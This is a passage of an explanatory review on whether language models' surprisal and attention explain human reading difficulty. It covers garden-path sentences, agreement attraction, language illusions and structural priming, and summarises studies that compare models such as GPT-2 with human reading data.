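The link between probability and delay comes from surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. In this theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to the word's surprisal in bits. If each bit adds 2 milliseconds to reading time, a word with a surprisal of 10 bits should take 16 milliseconds longer than an otherwise similar word with a surprisal of 2 bits.

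Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, set out the reasoning behind this. In Hale's version, a reader considers every sentence structure that fits the words so far, each with some probability, and the next word eliminates some of them:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ (total probability of the structures that still fit ÷ total probability of those that fitted before)

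If the structures still possible after a word have only a sixteenth of the earlier total probability, the word's surprisal is 4 bits. Levy showed, without assuming any particular grammar, that surprisal also equals a standard measure of how much the word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure. Under both accounts, garden-path sentences need no special explanation. "Remained" is hard because it rules out the structure that had most of the probability.

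The main alternative explanation is reanalysis. On this account, readers commit to one or a few sentence structures, and when a word fits none of them, they go back and build another. This repair takes time, on top of any extra time needed to read an improbable word.

Surprisal theory also predicts that reading difficulty depends on ratios of probabilities rather than differences. In an example from the review *Prediction in reading*, raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should have the same effect as raising it from 0.5 to 1. If prediction instead just gave readers a head start on likely words, it would make little difference whether an unlikely word had a probability of 0.001 or 0.0001, because readers would not have prepared for it in either case.

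### From bits to milliseconds

Many of these experiments use self-paced reading, in which participants press a key to bring up each word and the previous one disappears. A difficult word often delays the next word or two as well, which psychologists call spillover. Researchers therefore fit a formula like this one, where S stands for surprisal:

reading time = a + b₀ S(this word) + b₁ S(previous word) + b₂ S(word before that) + effects of length, frequency and position

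Researchers choose a, b₀, b₁ and b₂ to match the recorded times as closely as possible. The three b values, in milliseconds per bit, convert a model's surprisal into a predicted delay. The last terms account for the extra time that long and rare words take to read, regardless of surprisal.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, tested the theory on six datasets with over 2.2 million reading measurements, including eye-tracking and self-paced reading. They found that the relationship between surprisal and reading time was close to a straight line, although their statistical method allowed a curve of almost any shape. On data not used for fitting, surprisal predicted reading times better than raw probability did. Slightly bent curves did nearly as well, and a steeper one fitted better with two of the larger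 models, so the exact shape is less certain than the advantage over raw probability. Shain and colleagues do not claim that surprisal is the only source of difficulty.

These results show that readers are sensitive to how predictable words are. They are much weaker evidence about whether language models process sentences as people do, because surprisal from an n-gram model also helped predict reading times. An n-gram model is a table of how often short sequences of words occur in a collection of text, and it has no representation of sentence structure. Two systems can evidently track the same statistics of language by very different means, as the shared-problem explanation holds. Language models are less likely to be imitating recorded answers here than with syllogisms or the disease problem, because people hardly ever write down how long they spent on a word.

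### Larger models fit worse

In the data that Shain and colleagues analysed, surprisal from the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times much better than surprisal from GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. If people and models predicted words in the same way, one might expect better models to match readers better.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) had already reported this pattern in 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading data came from 181 people who read short stories at their own pace and 10 people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both kinds of text, the smallest model fitted the reading data best and the fit got steadily worse with size, although the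 larger models were better at predicting the next word.

To find out why, Oh and Schuler looked for the words whose reading times the larger models predicted worst. These were mainly names, other nouns and adjectives, where the largest model's surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest one's. After "Elvis", for example, a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so the formula predicts fast reading. But people tend to slow down at names, perhaps because a name calls up many associations.

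The same problem makes predicted reading times too long, rather than too short, for common words such as "would" and "and". Because a large model's surprisals are lower overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. But large and small models give these common words similar surprisals, so the higher rate leads to longer predicted times for the large model.

Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text, including rare phrases that few readers would know. The amount of training text also seems to matter. In a follow-up study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh (2023) compared models of different sizes at different stages of training. Most models of a size then in common use predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, then moved away from human expectations as training continued. Very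 small models predicted reading times less well, so some capacity is necessary.

The earlier study concluded that, beyond a certain level, the amount of training text mattered less than the number of parameters. It could not have found the peak because it used only fully trained models, and even GPT-2 was trained on an estimated 15 billion tokens. Current models are trained on far more. How well a model predicts text therefore does not show how well it predicts reading difficulty, and past a certain point, models that are better at the first are worse at the second.

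### The size of the garden-path effect

Ordinary stories and news articles contain few sentences that mislead readers, so a theory can fit them well and still fail on garden paths. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, had 2,000 people read difficult sentences at their own pace. Three of the types were garden paths:

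- The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm.
- The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm.
- When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm.

Adding the bracketed words or comma removes the ambiguity. The garden-path effect is the extra time people take to read the same later words when the bracketed part is missing. Each type had 24 sets of sentences, and between 220 and 440 people read each item, far more than in most such experiments.

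The same people also read ordinary sentences, which the researchers used to estimate how many milliseconds of extra reading time go with each bit of surprisal. They then applied that rate to the garden-path sentences. If surprisal theory is right and the model's probabilities are like people's, the same rate should hold for both kinds of sentence.

It did not. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the approximate figures for the first type of sentence. Without "who was", people took more than 300 milliseconds longer over "remained" and the next two words. GPT-2's surprisal for this stretch was about 4 bits higher, and each bit was worth roughly 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences:

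4 bits × 2 milliseconds per bit = 8 milliseconds

The human effect is nearly 40 times larger than surprisal predicts. Yoshida and colleagues describe a smaller gap in the same benchmark, with surprisal predicting between a tenth and a thirtieth of the delay, but this is still a severe underestimate.

A higher conversion rate would not help. To get 300 milliseconds from 4 bits, each bit would have to add 75 milliseconds, and a 10-bit word in an ordinary story would then take 750 milliseconds longer to read than a fully predictable one. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the delay would require 150 extra bits, so the missing "who was" would have to make the words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable. The models also got the order of difficulty wrong, which no single rate can correct. At the word after "remained", people slowed down most in the sentence with "fed", while GPT-2 predicted the largest delay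 in the one with "attacked".

GPT-2 gets the direction of the effect right, with higher surprisal in the ambiguous version of all three types. But this is weak evidence of a shared process. In English, "remained" is a less likely continuation of "The girl fed the lamb" than of "The girl who was fed the lamb", and any system that predicts English well should reflect this. The result is therefore likely whether or not the model reads as people do, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The size of the effect is a more demanding test. If prediction alone explains the delay, a system whose predictions matched those of readers should predict all of it, but GPT-2 predicts only a small fraction.

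Either GPT-2's probabilities differ from people's, or the delay includes something other than the cost of an improbable word.

### Giving the model human limits

Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, explored the first possibility. People read to understand, so an unexpected structure may affect them more than it affects a program that only has to guess words. The researchers trained a network to predict each word's grammatical role as well as the word itself, which gave them a separate measure of surprisal for structure. A word such as "microbes" can be surprising even when the structure is not. Using both kinds of surprisal usually enlarged the predicted garden-path effects, but they were still about a tenth of the size of the human effects or less. The network had an older design than GPT-2.

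Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested a different limit, the number of interpretations of a sentence that a reader can keep open at once. A language model may in effect keep many open, while a person may manage only a few. If people have dropped the correct interpretation by the time they reach "remained", the word should be much harder for them.

Researchers cannot easily count the interpretations inside GPT-2, because it has no explicit representation of them. The team therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, models that build a diagram of the sentence's structure as they go and predict the next word from it. The program keeps the *k* most probable diagrams, called parses, and averages their predictions:

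P(next word) = sum over the parses kept of P(next word | parse) × P(parse)

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of dropping a parse. Suppose the parse in which the girl does the feeding has a probability of 0.95 and the correct one 0.05, and that "remained" has a probability of 0.0001 under the first and 0.02 under the second. The word's overall probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.0011, so its surprisal is 9.8 bits. If the program has dropped the correct parse, the probability is 0.0001 and the surprisal is 13.3 bits. Dropping the correct parse therefore adds only 3.5 bits, or about 7 milliseconds of reading time at the rate above.

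The researchers trained 20 of these models and ran them with 12 values of *k* between 1 and 1,000. Consistent with the hypothesis, the predicted effects were generally largest when the program kept between 2 and 10 parses, and shrank as it kept more. The exception was that they were smallest with exactly one parse, because that parse was usually poor even for the unambiguous sentences, so "remained" was about equally improbable in both versions.

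At every value of *k*, the predicted delay was far smaller than the human one. The researchers also forced the model down the garden path by removing every parse compatible with the correct interpretation. This produced larger effects than guaranteeing that the correct parse was available, but they were still far too small. Even under the wrong interpretation, which makes "remained" ungrammatical, the models give the word too high a probability, so the number of interpretations is not the main problem.

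Reading times on ordinary sentences are evidence against a fixed limit on the number of parses people keep. The program's fit to these times improved as it kept more parses, with little further gain beyond about 25. If people had one fixed limit, the same value of *k* should have been best for both kinds of sentence.

Too much training text cannot explain the failure either. Half of the models learnt from a collection of 100 million words, designed to approximate the language a child encounters before adulthood. This is a small fraction of the two billion tokens at which Oh found the best fit.

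### When readers look back

Alternatively, the delay may include time spent repairing the initial parse. Self-paced reading can't separate this from the extra time needed to process an improbable word, because participants can't look back at earlier words and each reading time covers everything that happens between two key presses.

In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people reading whole sentences. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models that varied in design and training settings. When readers moved straight on from the critical word, surprisal largely accounted for the extra time they had spent on it. But ambiguity also made readers more likely to go back and reread, and surprisal did not explain this increase or the time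 spent rereading. The pattern was similar for all the estimates, so it is unlikely to be specific to GPT-2.

This result suggests that the models' expectations are reasonably close to people's and that a separate repair process causes most of the difficulty. If the models' probabilities were badly wrong for these sentences, the predictions for forward reading should have been wrong too. But in some of the forward trials, the reader may have happened to choose the right interpretation from the start and had nothing to repair. The good fit would then show only that surprisal works when the sentence doesn't mislead the reader, and the rereading would still need another explanation.

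### A model fitted to the delays

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model's surprisal alone could predict the human delays, and they tried to make such a model rather than test existing ones.

They continued training three sizes of GPT-2 on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected. At each step, a program used the words outside the critical region to estimate how many milliseconds of reading time each bit of surprisal added. It then used this rate to predict reading times for both those words and the critical words, and adjusted GPT-2's weights to reduce the errors. A penalty kept the rate close to its original value. Without the penalty, training lowered the surprisal of the other words, which raised the rate and inflated the predicted delays without making the critical words any less probable.

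For each test, the researchers held out one pair of sentences of each type and did not train on any sentences that shared their ambiguous verbs or critical words. The smallest model did best. The table shows the share of the human delay that it predicted at the word after "remained".

| Type of sentence | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7% | 73% |
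| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

The model also got the order of difficulty right. Training on only the first type of sentence raised the predicted delay for the others, from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for sentences with "found" and from 18.1 to 48.9 for those with "attacked". The human delays, inferred from the published percentages, were roughly 50 and 120 milliseconds, so the transfer was nearly complete for "found" and partial for "attacked". The model had therefore learnt something more general than a list of difficult words or a single sentence pattern. It also predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before in all three collections tested.

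Yoshida and colleagues say that the model largely kept its general abilities. Its accuracy on a grammar test fell only from 82% to 80%, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 53 to 80 on one set of stories. They point out that 80 is far below the score of a model that guesses at random, about 50,000, but the same would be true of almost any trained model. The new GPT-2 is noticeably worse at predicting text but better at predicting readers' behavior, which fits Oh and Schuler's findings about larger models.

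Such training might reproduce any pattern of delays, whatever its cause, so the researchers tried it on a difficulty that psychologists usually attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that in the first phrase they have to retrieve "the reporter" from further back. Surprisal predicts the reverse, because the words "the senator" make a verb easier to anticipate.

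Here the training mostly failed. The best model predicted only 22% of the human difference, and the fit to ordinary text got worse in most cases. This is some evidence that surprisal can account for the garden-path delay but not every kind of difficulty. However, the two experiments used different formulas. For the memory experiment, the researchers left out the surprisal of the preceding words to keep the model from fitting the effect as spillover from "the senator". They acknowledge that more training data might change the result.

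### What could count against surprisal theory?

Because existing models failed, Huang and colleagues had concluded that predicting the next word is probably not enough to explain how people process sentences. The new model weakens that argument by showing that probabilities with nearly the right effect exist, though it doesn't show that people have those probabilities. GPT-2's probabilities came from training it to fit human delays, which may include time spent repairing a misreading. If so, the training has simply turned repair time into very low probabilities.

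Yoshida and colleagues recognise that this is a problem for the theory they were defending. Under surprisal theory, reading times follow from probabilities in the reader's mind, but the theory doesn't specify how to find those probabilities independently of the reading times. The traditional method is to ask many people to guess the next word and count their answers. Garden paths depend on very small probabilities, and this method can't distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a million without an enormous number of participants. If researchers can train a model in any way they like, they may always be able to find one that fits the reading times, in which case no result could refute the theory.

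They propose two remedies. The first is to restrict how the probabilities may arise, for example by requiring a model to learn them only from natural text, in the amount a person encounters. This would disqualify their own model, and the repeated failures of ordinary models would be strong evidence against the claim that surprisal explains the whole delay. The second is to require that the competing structures and their probabilities exist in the reader's brain. Evidence from the brain could then refute the theory, and reanalysis would become a real alternative to it, because a reader who already has the correct structure in mind does not need to build it later.

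Eye movements offer a more immediate test. Ordinary models already account for most of the extra time on trials in which readers continue without looking back. A model that assigns enough surprisal to explain the whole delay in self-paced reading should therefore predict too long a delay on those trials, unless each bit of surprisal is taken to add fewer milliseconds there. Yoshida and colleagues could not check this because they used only self-paced reading.

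## Grammatical and semantic illusions

Readers notice when a garden-path sentence goes wrong, because they suddenly can't make sense of it. There are other sentences in which something is wrong and readers tend not to notice. Four kinds are well known:

- **Agreement attraction:** "The key to the cabinets are on the table." The verb should be "is", because the subject is "key".
- **Illusory licensing:** "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear." The word "ever" normally needs a negative that applies to its own clause, as in "No hunter will ever shoot a bear". Here the "no" only helps to describe the hunter.
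- **Comparative illusion:** "More people have been to Russia than I have." This sounds fine until one asks what it compares. The first half is about a number of people, but the second half gives no number to set against it.
- **Moses illusion:** "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although it was Noah who had the ark.

People accept these sentences at first but reject them when they think about them. They know the rule or the fact, so the mistake must come from how they process the sentence. Edited text also rarely contains such sentences, so a language model has little to copy. Imitation is therefore a weaker explanation here than for belief bias or the disease problem, though it remains possible for agreement errors, which people do make in writing.

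### Keys, cabinets and memory

Bock and Miller (1991) gave people the beginnings of sentences to complete. After "The key to the cabinets", people often produced a plural verb. Similarly, readers slow down at "are" in "The key to the cabinet are", but less if the second noun is "cabinets".

The leading explanation is cue-based retrieval, which *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) describes in detail. People can keep only one to three items in the focus of attention, so when they reach a verb they usually have to retrieve its subject from memory, using cues from the verb. "Are" calls for a noun that is a subject and plural. "Key" matches only the first cue and "cabinets" only the second, and people sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. When they do, they miss the error and don't slow down to resolve it, which shortens the average reading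 time.

The account also explains why "The key to the cabinets is" causes little trouble. "Key" matches both cues, and "cabinets" matches neither. But the account predicts attraction in "The keys to the cabinet is", because "cabinet" matches the singular cue, and people show little or no attraction there. To explain this, the account needs an extra assumption, for example that memory marks nouns as plural but not as singular.

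### Attention as a kind of retrieval

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, pointed out that attention heads do something similar. At each word, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, which plays the part of the cues. Every earlier word has a list called a key, which plays the part of its features in memory. The head multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

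weight of word *j* = exp(score of *j*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all earlier words

In this invented example, a noun scores 2 for being the subject and 1 for matching the verb's number. The weights below cover only the two nouns.

| Sentence | Score of "key" | Score of the other noun | Weight on "key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet are | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The key to the cabinets are | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
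| The key to the cabinets is | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |

The plural noun draws attention weight away from the subject only when the verb is wrong, which matches the pattern in people. In a real model, training on next-word prediction produces the queries and keys, so nobody has to program these features in. Ryu and Lewis found that GPT-2's surprisal at an ungrammatical verb was lower when another noun matched the verb's number, and that attention in a few specialised heads was consistent with this kind of interference.

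Unlike a person, who is thought to retrieve one item at a time, an attention head returns a weighted blend of many. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which would amount to 144 retrievals per word, whereas the theory of human retrieval allows only one or two.

The timing also differs. In the human account, the verb starts the search. But GPT-2 computes the probability of "are" before it receives the word, so attention from the verb back to the nouns cannot lower the verb's surprisal. The reduction must come from earlier steps, in which the model gathers information about grammatical number to predict the verb. Attraction in surprisal and attraction in attention at the verb are therefore separate findings.

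Timkey and Linzen built a model closer to the theory of human sentence processing, with a single attention head that allows only one retrieval per word. They trained 15 versions on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. The human results came from an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022), in which people memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence and judged whether the verb could continue it. Some sentences had errors of meaning instead of grammar. People were more willing to accept "cuts" after "The drawer with the knife" than after "The drawer with the handle", although a drawer cannot cut anything.

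The researchers divided the head's weight on the subject by its combined weight on the two nouns and treated the result as the probability that a person would notice the problem. This probability fell when the second noun matched the verb in number or in meaning. When it matched in both, the two effects added together, as they did in people.

The effect sizes did not match those in people, however. People rejected 75–90% of the faulty sentences that had no misleading noun, while the model's figure was between 0.53 and 0.56, barely more than an even split between the nouns. Grammatical number also affected the model's attention more than meaning did, whereas people showed no such difference. A single head can thus produce the kind of interference seen in people, but its retrieval is much less selective than a person's.

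### Which human asymmetries the models share

Testing whether a noun misleads models only under the conditions in which it misleads people is stricter than testing for attraction alone. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested 11 base models with up to 4 billion parameters, including two from Google's Gemma 3 family. They used sentences from a reading study by Wagers and colleagues (2009), in which people showed attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong.

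In the first set of sentences, the misleading noun was in a phrase such as "on the posters". The table gives the average change in the verb's surprisal when that noun differed in number from the subject.

| Sentence | Effect in people | Change in the models (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the posters was | None | −0.1 |
| The slogan on the posters were | Easier to read | −2.4 |
| The slogans on the poster were | None | 0.0 |
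| The slogans on the poster was | None | −0.4 |

This is close to the human pattern, and all 11 models showed the main effect. Nine of them also showed a small effect in the last kind of sentence, where Wagers and colleagues found none in people. Von der Malsburg and Padó are reluctant to call this a failure, because researchers have rarely tested such sentences and two studies of speech did find the effect.

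The plural noun "posters" weakened the models' preference for the correct verb but did not reverse it. On average, the models assigned "was" about 150 times the probability of "were" after "The slogan on the poster", and about 31 times after "The slogan on the posters".

In the second set, the misleading noun came before the subject, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote". These sentences better separate the explanations. In "The slogan on the posters were", the plural noun is close to the verb, so a system that gave too much weight to recent words would make the human error without anything like retrieval from memory. In the sentence about the marines, the nearest noun is the singular "officer", so such a system should not make the error. Cue-based retrieval still predicts attraction, because "marines" matches the plural verb regardless of its position.

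People showed the same pattern as before. For eight of the 11 models, "want" was also less surprising after "marines" than after "marine", which is some evidence that the models do more than favor recent words. But for ten models, the correct verb in "The marine who the officers want to promote" was less surprising than in the version with "marines". Retrieval theory predicts the opposite, if it predicts any difference, and people showed no difference. No model reproduced the whole human pattern, and results varied between models.

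The two sets also differed in their verbs. The first used "was" and "were", which are easy to predict, while the second used verbs such as "want", whose average surprisal was about twice as high in grammatical sentences. Von der Malsburg and Padó considered whether the models' estimates were less reliable for such verbs. If so, larger models should have done better, but the Gemma models were the least human-like. A version of the first set with verbs like "want" would test the effect of sentence structure separately.

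Older networks had shown a similarly mixed record. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, simulated six human experiments with LSTMs, a type of network that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. For experiments in which people complete a sentence, they used the model's probabilities for the two forms of the verb:

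P(plural verb) = P(are) ÷ (P(is) + P(are))

As in people, plural nouns caused more errors in the networks than singular ones did, and attraction differed in the same way between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But the networks did not reproduce the effect of distance within the sentence's structure, as opposed to distance in words. They also did not reproduce people's tendency to use more plural verbs after a singular subject such as "gang" when they are thinking of its members individually. GPT-2 made fewer errors than the LSTMs, but its errors were not consistently more human-like.

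### Did the models learn the errors from text?

People make agreement errors in writing, so a model could learn them directly from its training text. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise this possibility and suggest it might explain why models from the same family, which share much of their training, behaved alike. Arehalli and Linzen found that the same kind of network made different errors when trained on encyclopedia articles than when trained on news. This shows that the training text affects the errors, but not that the networks were copying mistakes from it.

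Counting errors in the training text would help test this. In the sentences about slogans and posters, a plural noun before the verb lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits, which makes the word about five times as probable. If the models had only learnt how often writers make each mistake, "were" should be about five times as common after phrases like "the slogan on the posters" as after ones like "the slogan on the poster". A much smaller ratio would be evidence against simple copying. Von der Malsburg and Padó leave the analysis of training text to future work.

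### "Ever", comparisons and negation

Language models are less likely to have copied the other grammatical illusions, because people seldom write such sentences except when discussing the illusions. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested illusory licensing, the comparative illusion and the depth-charge illusion, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." People take this to mean that we should treat every head injury, but it actually means that we should ignore every one, just as "No head injury is too trivial to be treated" means that we should treat every one.

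The study used four models released between 2018 and 2022. For each illusion, it had 32 sets of sentences, each including the illusion, an acceptable sentence and a plainly faulty one. For "ever", the faulty sentence was "The hunter who the villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", which has no negative. The researchers counted an illusion if a model rated the misleading sentence as better than the plainly faulty one. They measured this by the surprisal of one important word and by the perplexity of the whole sentence.

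| Illusion | Models showing it by surprisal | Models showing it by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever" | All four | None |
| Comparative | None | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Depth-charge | RoBERTa, GPT-3 | None |

Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are more susceptible to illusions of grammar than to illusions of meaning. The surprisal results support this, but the perplexity results do not, because no model showed the illusion with "ever" when measured by perplexity. Perplexity may be a poor test of that illusion because it also includes how unexpected the earlier words "no villager" are.

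The models' results for "ever" look human-like when the negative word is "no", but all four models also showed the illusion with "never" when measured by surprisal. People do not show it with "never", "didn't" or "did not". The models seem to have assigned "ever" a higher probability after a negative word even when that word was in the wrong place, which is a simpler pattern than the human one. The human illusion also appears only when people have to judge quickly or read word by word, and these model measures have no equivalent of that time pressure.

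Not being fooled by an illusion doesn't show that a model understood the sentence, either. The same models rated senseless versions of the depth-charge sentence as better than sensible ones when it ended in "too ... to not". A person fooled by the head-injury sentence can work out its literal meaning with some effort, but these models had trouble with the negatives themselves. Current models are far more capable, so this weakness may not apply to them.

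### Moses and Snoopy

In the Moses illusion, people overlook a factually wrong word in a question, and they are more likely to miss it when it is close in meaning to the right one. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested models with questions such as "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?" Other versions replaced "cat" with the correct word, "dog", or with "mouse", which is further from "dog" in meaning. The researchers gave each model every item 1,000 times and told it to answer the question or say "wrong" if it detected an error.

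The January 2023 version of ChatGPT reported an error in 13% of questions with a close substitute, in 17% with a distant one and in none with the right word. Cai and colleagues count this as a human-like illusion. The difference between the two kinds of substitute is small, though, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out items that earlier papers had printed as examples. Vicuna, a smaller open model, reported errors in only about 2% of the faulty questions of either kind, and on average did so slightly more often with close substitutes than with distant ones, the opposite of the human pattern.

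ChatGPT also overlooked 83% of the distant substitutes. It may have tended to answer questions rather than object to them, much as some models tend to call every argument invalid. Or it may have lacked the relevant facts, in which case its errors were not illusions. People who fall for the Moses question usually know that the ark was Noah's. In a fairer test, researchers would first ask the model what kind of animal Snoopy is, and then count only the questions for which it had the facts right. They would also need a model that reliably catches distant substitutes, so that missing the close ones would be evidence of an illusion.

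## Structural priming and abstract syntax

The form of one sentence can influence the form of the next. English has two common ways to describe an act of giving, the double-object form ("The nun gave the monk the book") and the prepositional form ("The nun gave the book to the monk"). Someone who has just heard one of these forms is more likely to use it in their next description, even if they are describing an unrelated event. Psychologists call this structural priming. The first sentence is the prime and the later one is the target. Reusing a form is a bias rather than a mistake, because both forms are correct.

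Kathryn Bock described the effect in *Syntactic persistence in language production* (1986), and found it with active and passive sentences too. She and others argued that if the prime and the target share no important words and aren't about similar things, what carries over is most likely their structure, so the mind must represent structure separately from particular words. The same argument should apply to language models. If a model had learnt only which words tend to appear together, an unrelated prime would not make either form more likely.

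### Measuring priming in a model

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, compared the probability of a target after two primes that have the same content but different structures:

priming score = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

Here is an example with made-up probabilities, in units of 10⁻¹⁸, which is about the average probability of a whole sentence in their study:

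| Target | After "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" | After "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken" |
|---|---|---|
| The guest threw the pot to the lady | 6 | 4 |
| The guest threw the lady the pot | 3 | 6 |

With natural logarithms, the prepositional target scores ln(6 ÷ 4) = 0.41 and the double-object target scores ln(6 ÷ 3) = 0.69. A score of 0 would mean that the prime's structure made no difference.

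One positive score is not enough to show structural priming, because some primes make any following sentence more probable. Suppose the double-object prime doubled both probabilities in its column, to 8 and 12. The double-object score would rise to 1.39, but the prepositional score would fall to −0.29. Sinclair and colleagues call this pattern biased priming and don't count it as evidence that the model has recognised the shared structure.

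That may be too strict, because experiments on people usually record which of the two forms they choose. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates each form's share of the two targets' combined probability. In the example, the prepositional form's share is 6 ÷ 9 = 67% after the prepositional prime and 4 ÷ 10 = 40% after the other prime. Doubling both numbers in the second column leaves the 40% unchanged. A model can therefore have a negative priming score for one form and still shift its choice towards the prime's form, as people do.

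### Priming without shared words

Sinclair and colleagues built PRIME-LM, a collection of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs, by filling sentence templates with common words. In the core set, the prime and target shared no nouns or verbs, and had no words that people associate with each other. They also used different articles ("a" or "the") and different prepositions ("for" or "to"). For example, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" was a prime for "The professor sent the tea to the band". Active and passive pairs were slightly less strict, since every English passive of this kind needs "by".

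Most of the models showed some priming for most of the structures, and two large versions of GPT-2 had positive priming scores for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime in 65% of prepositional cases, 72% of double-object cases, 61% of active cases and 81% of passive cases. If structure made no difference, these figures should be about 50%.

The effect also persisted when the researchers made some phrases longer, such as "the awful tea from Spain" instead of "the tea". The prime and target then had the same overall structure but different sequences of nouns, adjectives and prepositions. Scores fell in several conditions but remained positive, so the model was not relying only on a matching sequence.

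GPT-2 Large's sensitivity to structure depended more on meaning than people's does. People show about as much priming from grammatical but nonsensical sentences, such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate", as from sensible ones. With nonsensical primes, GPT-2 Large's priming scores became negative for prepositional and active targets and fell for double-object and passive targets.

People usually show weaker priming when other sentences come between the prime and the target, and stronger priming when they meet the same structure repeatedly. To test for fading, Sinclair and colleagues placed the prime among short fillers such as "You might come". The priming score fell as the prime moved farther from the target, drastically for sentences about giving and less for active and passive ones. They also tested one to five primes in a row, and the score rose with each added prime.

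Both results look human-like, but the conditions compared were not fully matched. In each case, the researchers subtracted the target's log-probability after a single prime of the other structure, without fillers or repetition. Five sentences built from the same templates might make another such sentence more probable whatever its structure, and a filler such as "You might come" may make a sentence about a professor sending tea less probable whatever its structure. Using the same fillers and the same number of primes on both sides would separate these effects from the effect of structure.

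### What makes priming stronger

People show more priming when the prime and target have the same verb, which psychologists call the lexical boost. Cai and colleagues looked for it in two chat models, ChatGPT and Vicuna, by having them complete sentences. The beginning "The racing driver gave the torn overall..." leads to a prepositional ending, while "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic..." leads to a double-object one. The models then completed a neutral beginning, such as "The patient showed...". ChatGPT used the prepositional form in 71% of its completions after a prepositional prime and 58% after a double-object prime. The figures for Vicuna were 81% and 51%. In both models, priming was stronger when the two sentences had the same verb.

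In people, a repeated verb may strengthen priming because it has already activated the structure it appeared in. A language model could also produce this result by copying. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. After a second "showed", similar heads could favour the kind of phrase that followed the first one. The lexical boost is therefore likely under both explanations and does little to distinguish them.

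Repeated function words, such as "to" and "the", are more informative because they do not seem to strengthen priming in people. In PRIME-LM, repeating all the function words increased the scores for active and double-object targets more than repeating the verb did. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) also found that function words were important in larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters, where a shared preposition was one of the strongest predictors of priming.

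Jumelet and colleagues also measured priming word by word. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" have the same first four words. Those words don't show which structure is coming, so any score on them reflects a general effect of the prime. When they analysed what predicts the strength of priming, Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted only the words from the point where the two structures diverge.

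One predictor of priming strength was how unexpected the prime was. People show an inverse frequency effect, in which structures prime more strongly when they are rarer or when the prime's verb seldom takes them. A leading explanation is that people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations more after a bigger surprise. In the models, too, primes with higher surprisal had stronger effects, and verbs that favoured the prepositional form were associated with stronger double-object priming.

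However, the models differed from people in which structures were less expected. The models favoured the prepositional form for most verbs, whereas some studies of American English find that people use the double-object form about twice as often. The models' ranking of verbs by preference also correlated only weakly with the human ranking. Because the less expected form seems to prime more in both models and people, this may explain why the models showed more priming for the double-object form, while people usually show more for the prepositional form.

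Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, found priming when newer models completed sentences freely. They gave seven base models from the Gemma, Qwen, EuroLLM and Phi families a prime followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The student sent the". Without a prime, the models usually continued with no recipient. A prime made its structure more common, especially when the new sentence began with a noun from the prime. Sentences that repeated the structure also repeated more words and meanings from the prime.

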